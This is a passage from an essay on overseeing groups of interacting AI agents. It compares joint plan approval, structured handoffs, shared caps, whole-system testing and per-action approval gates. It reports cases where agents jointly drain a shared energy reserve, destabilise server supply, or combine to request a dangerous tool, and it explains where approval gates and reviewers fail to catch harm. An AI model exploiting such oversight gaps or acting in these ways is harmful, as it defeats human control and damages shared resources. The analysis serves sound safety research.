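They distinguish several obstacles to finding the cause of a failure. The record may have gaps, or it may be complete but so long that nobody can find the decisive step. Better records and search tools help with both. But sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. In the experiment with the drained energy reserve, for example, a perfect record would show only four agents repeatedly asking for a little too much.

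Control weakens further when the agents belong to different organisations. Each company can read its own logs but not its partner's, and it can't inspect the other agent's instructions or stop it. Even a shared form may not prevent misunderstandings if one company uses "deadline" to mean the day goods leave the warehouse and the other uses it to mean the day they arrive. Once an agent has agreed to a purchase, its owner usually needs the seller's cooperation to undo it. On the open internet, a company may not know whether it is dealing with a person or an agent.

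The framework is based on published research and conversations with companies, and it doesn't measure how often these failures occur. Reid and colleagues found that few companies deliberately connect their agents yet. But agents that work for different employees already use the same documents, calendars and code, so a company may have interacting agents without having decided to connect them.

### Approving joint plans

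The most direct remedy is to have one person approve several agents' plans together. That person could see, for example, that two agents each plan to delete the copy of a database that the other is relying on. The approver should accept or reject the plans as a whole, because changing one agent's plan may make another's dangerous, as happened in the mid-air collision over Überlingen.

Joint plans become hard to review as the number of agents grows. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might conflict, and 200 agents form 19,900. A company can reduce the work by jointly reviewing only agents that share data, money or equipment. It also needs someone with authority over all of those agents. *Worse Together* points out that a team lead isn't always available when different people's agents start to interact without anyone planning it.

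To know which agents to review together, the company needs a map of how they interact. Reid and colleagues suggest a diagram of how information flows between agents. The map should also show which agents change the same quantity, because the two that supplied servers to the website never exchanged a message. With this map, an engineer could have spotted the overlap before either agent ran. The company has to update the map as teams add agents, and it won't show connections through the outside world, such as when two agents respond to the same market price.

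### Readable handoffs and shared limits

Reid and colleagues consider structured handoffs among the most effective measures. In these, agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In their example, an employee asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent. If the request is free text, the booking agent treats the traveller as an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. On a form, the field for the departure airport is blank, which prompts the agent to ask for it.

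Forms also give reviewers something short to read, and the company can test whether they understand it. Reid and colleagues propose giving reviewers a completed job and asking them to reconstruct what happened and identify where they could have intervened. If they can't do this with plenty of time, they probably can't do it while the agents are running. But forms don't help when agents affect each other without communicating, as the agents with the shared reserve did.

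Shared limits suit those cases better. A cap of 9 kWh a night on total withdrawals would have protected the reserve without anyone having to read a request. For the website, the two teams could agree that their agents will together correct no more than 28 per cent of any shortage per minute. But a cap on energy or servers, like other preset limits, would not stop an agent from combining harmless facts into a sensitive one.

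### Testing the whole system

A company can look for unexpected interactions by running all its agents together in a test environment before relying on them. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a narrow range of actions, then adding more, and introducing faults such as late answers and corrupted messages. The tests should also include approval delays, because agents that work well together when approval is instant may not when it takes five minutes.

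The energy experiment also shows how such tests can mislead. All 30 runs with a fast-refilling reserve went well. By the 3/n rule, a company could have concluded that fewer than one run in ten would go wrong. When the reserve refilled more slowly, the same agents with the same instructions drained it. That estimate applies only to the conditions the company tested, and groups of agents can behave very differently once a shared resource becomes scarce.

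Tests are also expensive, since the number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different results. When agents belong to several organisations, no single company can assemble the full system. It can test against plausible stand-ins for the other organisations' agents, but those may not behave like the real ones. Reid and colleagues would prefer that organisations sharing a platform test together.

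### Stopping the last irreversible step

Supporters of approval gates can reply that a group of agents usually does lasting harm through some particular action. However confused the agents' reasoning was, one of them still has to send the email, make the payment or delete the data. A reviewer at that point only has to judge whether the action is safe now, without reconstructing how the agents got there.

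Approving requests one at a time could stop some failures between systems that testing each agent separately would miss. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe alone and unsafe together. One agent never asks to use any tool, and the other always stops harmlessly when it runs alone, but together they request a dangerous tool. An approval gate on that tool could stop them, because the danger still takes the form of a single request for a tool that somebody has already classed as dangerous.

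One agent may copy a customer list into a folder before another tries to make the folder public. A reviewer can prevent the leak without knowing how the list got there if the approval screen lists what the folder contains at that moment. Tomašev and colleagues would use human checks in roughly this way, at the point where payments, messages and code leave their proposed marketplace.

Approving decisions one at a time prevents these failures only if the last step before the failure looks dangerous. The request that tips an energy reserve into decline looks like the one before it. The two server agents fail through swings that get larger, so there is no last step to refuse. Refusing an action can also be unsafe when other systems are relying on it. Reviewers also have to notice the danger, and Anthropic's testers noticed it in fewer than one in seven clearly dangerous commands.

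Approving decisions one at a time is worth keeping for actions that are irreversible and easy to recognise, regardless of which agent proposes them or what led up to them. It is a poor way to control totals, rates and timing, and a long approval delay can make these worse.

### What would settle the question

Investigators could start by reviewing real failures that involved more than one agent. For each, they would ask whether a careful person who saw only the approval screen would have refused at least one of the actions. If the answer were yes in 80 cases out of 100, companies should spend most of their effort on better approval gates, but if it were yes in only 20, they should spend more of it on joint plans and shared limits.

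A study of whether approving decisions one at a time prevents failures between systems would have to include minor incidents. Reid and colleagues note that the public mostly hears about dramatic failures, such as an agent that deletes a database. These are more likely to involve one obviously dangerous action, so a study based on news reports would overstate how well single approvals work.

An experiment could compare the remedies. Researchers would give identical groups of agents the same work and randomly assign each group to approval of decisions one at a time, approval of joint plans, shared limits alone, or shared limits with approval of irreversible actions. Each arrangement would get the same amount of human time. Some tasks would have a clear last step, while in others the harm would build up gradually. The researchers would measure the damage and the useful work completed, and count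 the stale approvals and deadlocks.

Researchers should also vary the approval delay. In the server example, two agents that each correct 20 per cent of a shortage should settle down when approval takes three minutes, but swing more and more widely when it takes four. If capable agents notice the swings and correct less, the equation overstates the instability. If they don't, giving reviewers one more minute could make a company's agents unstable.
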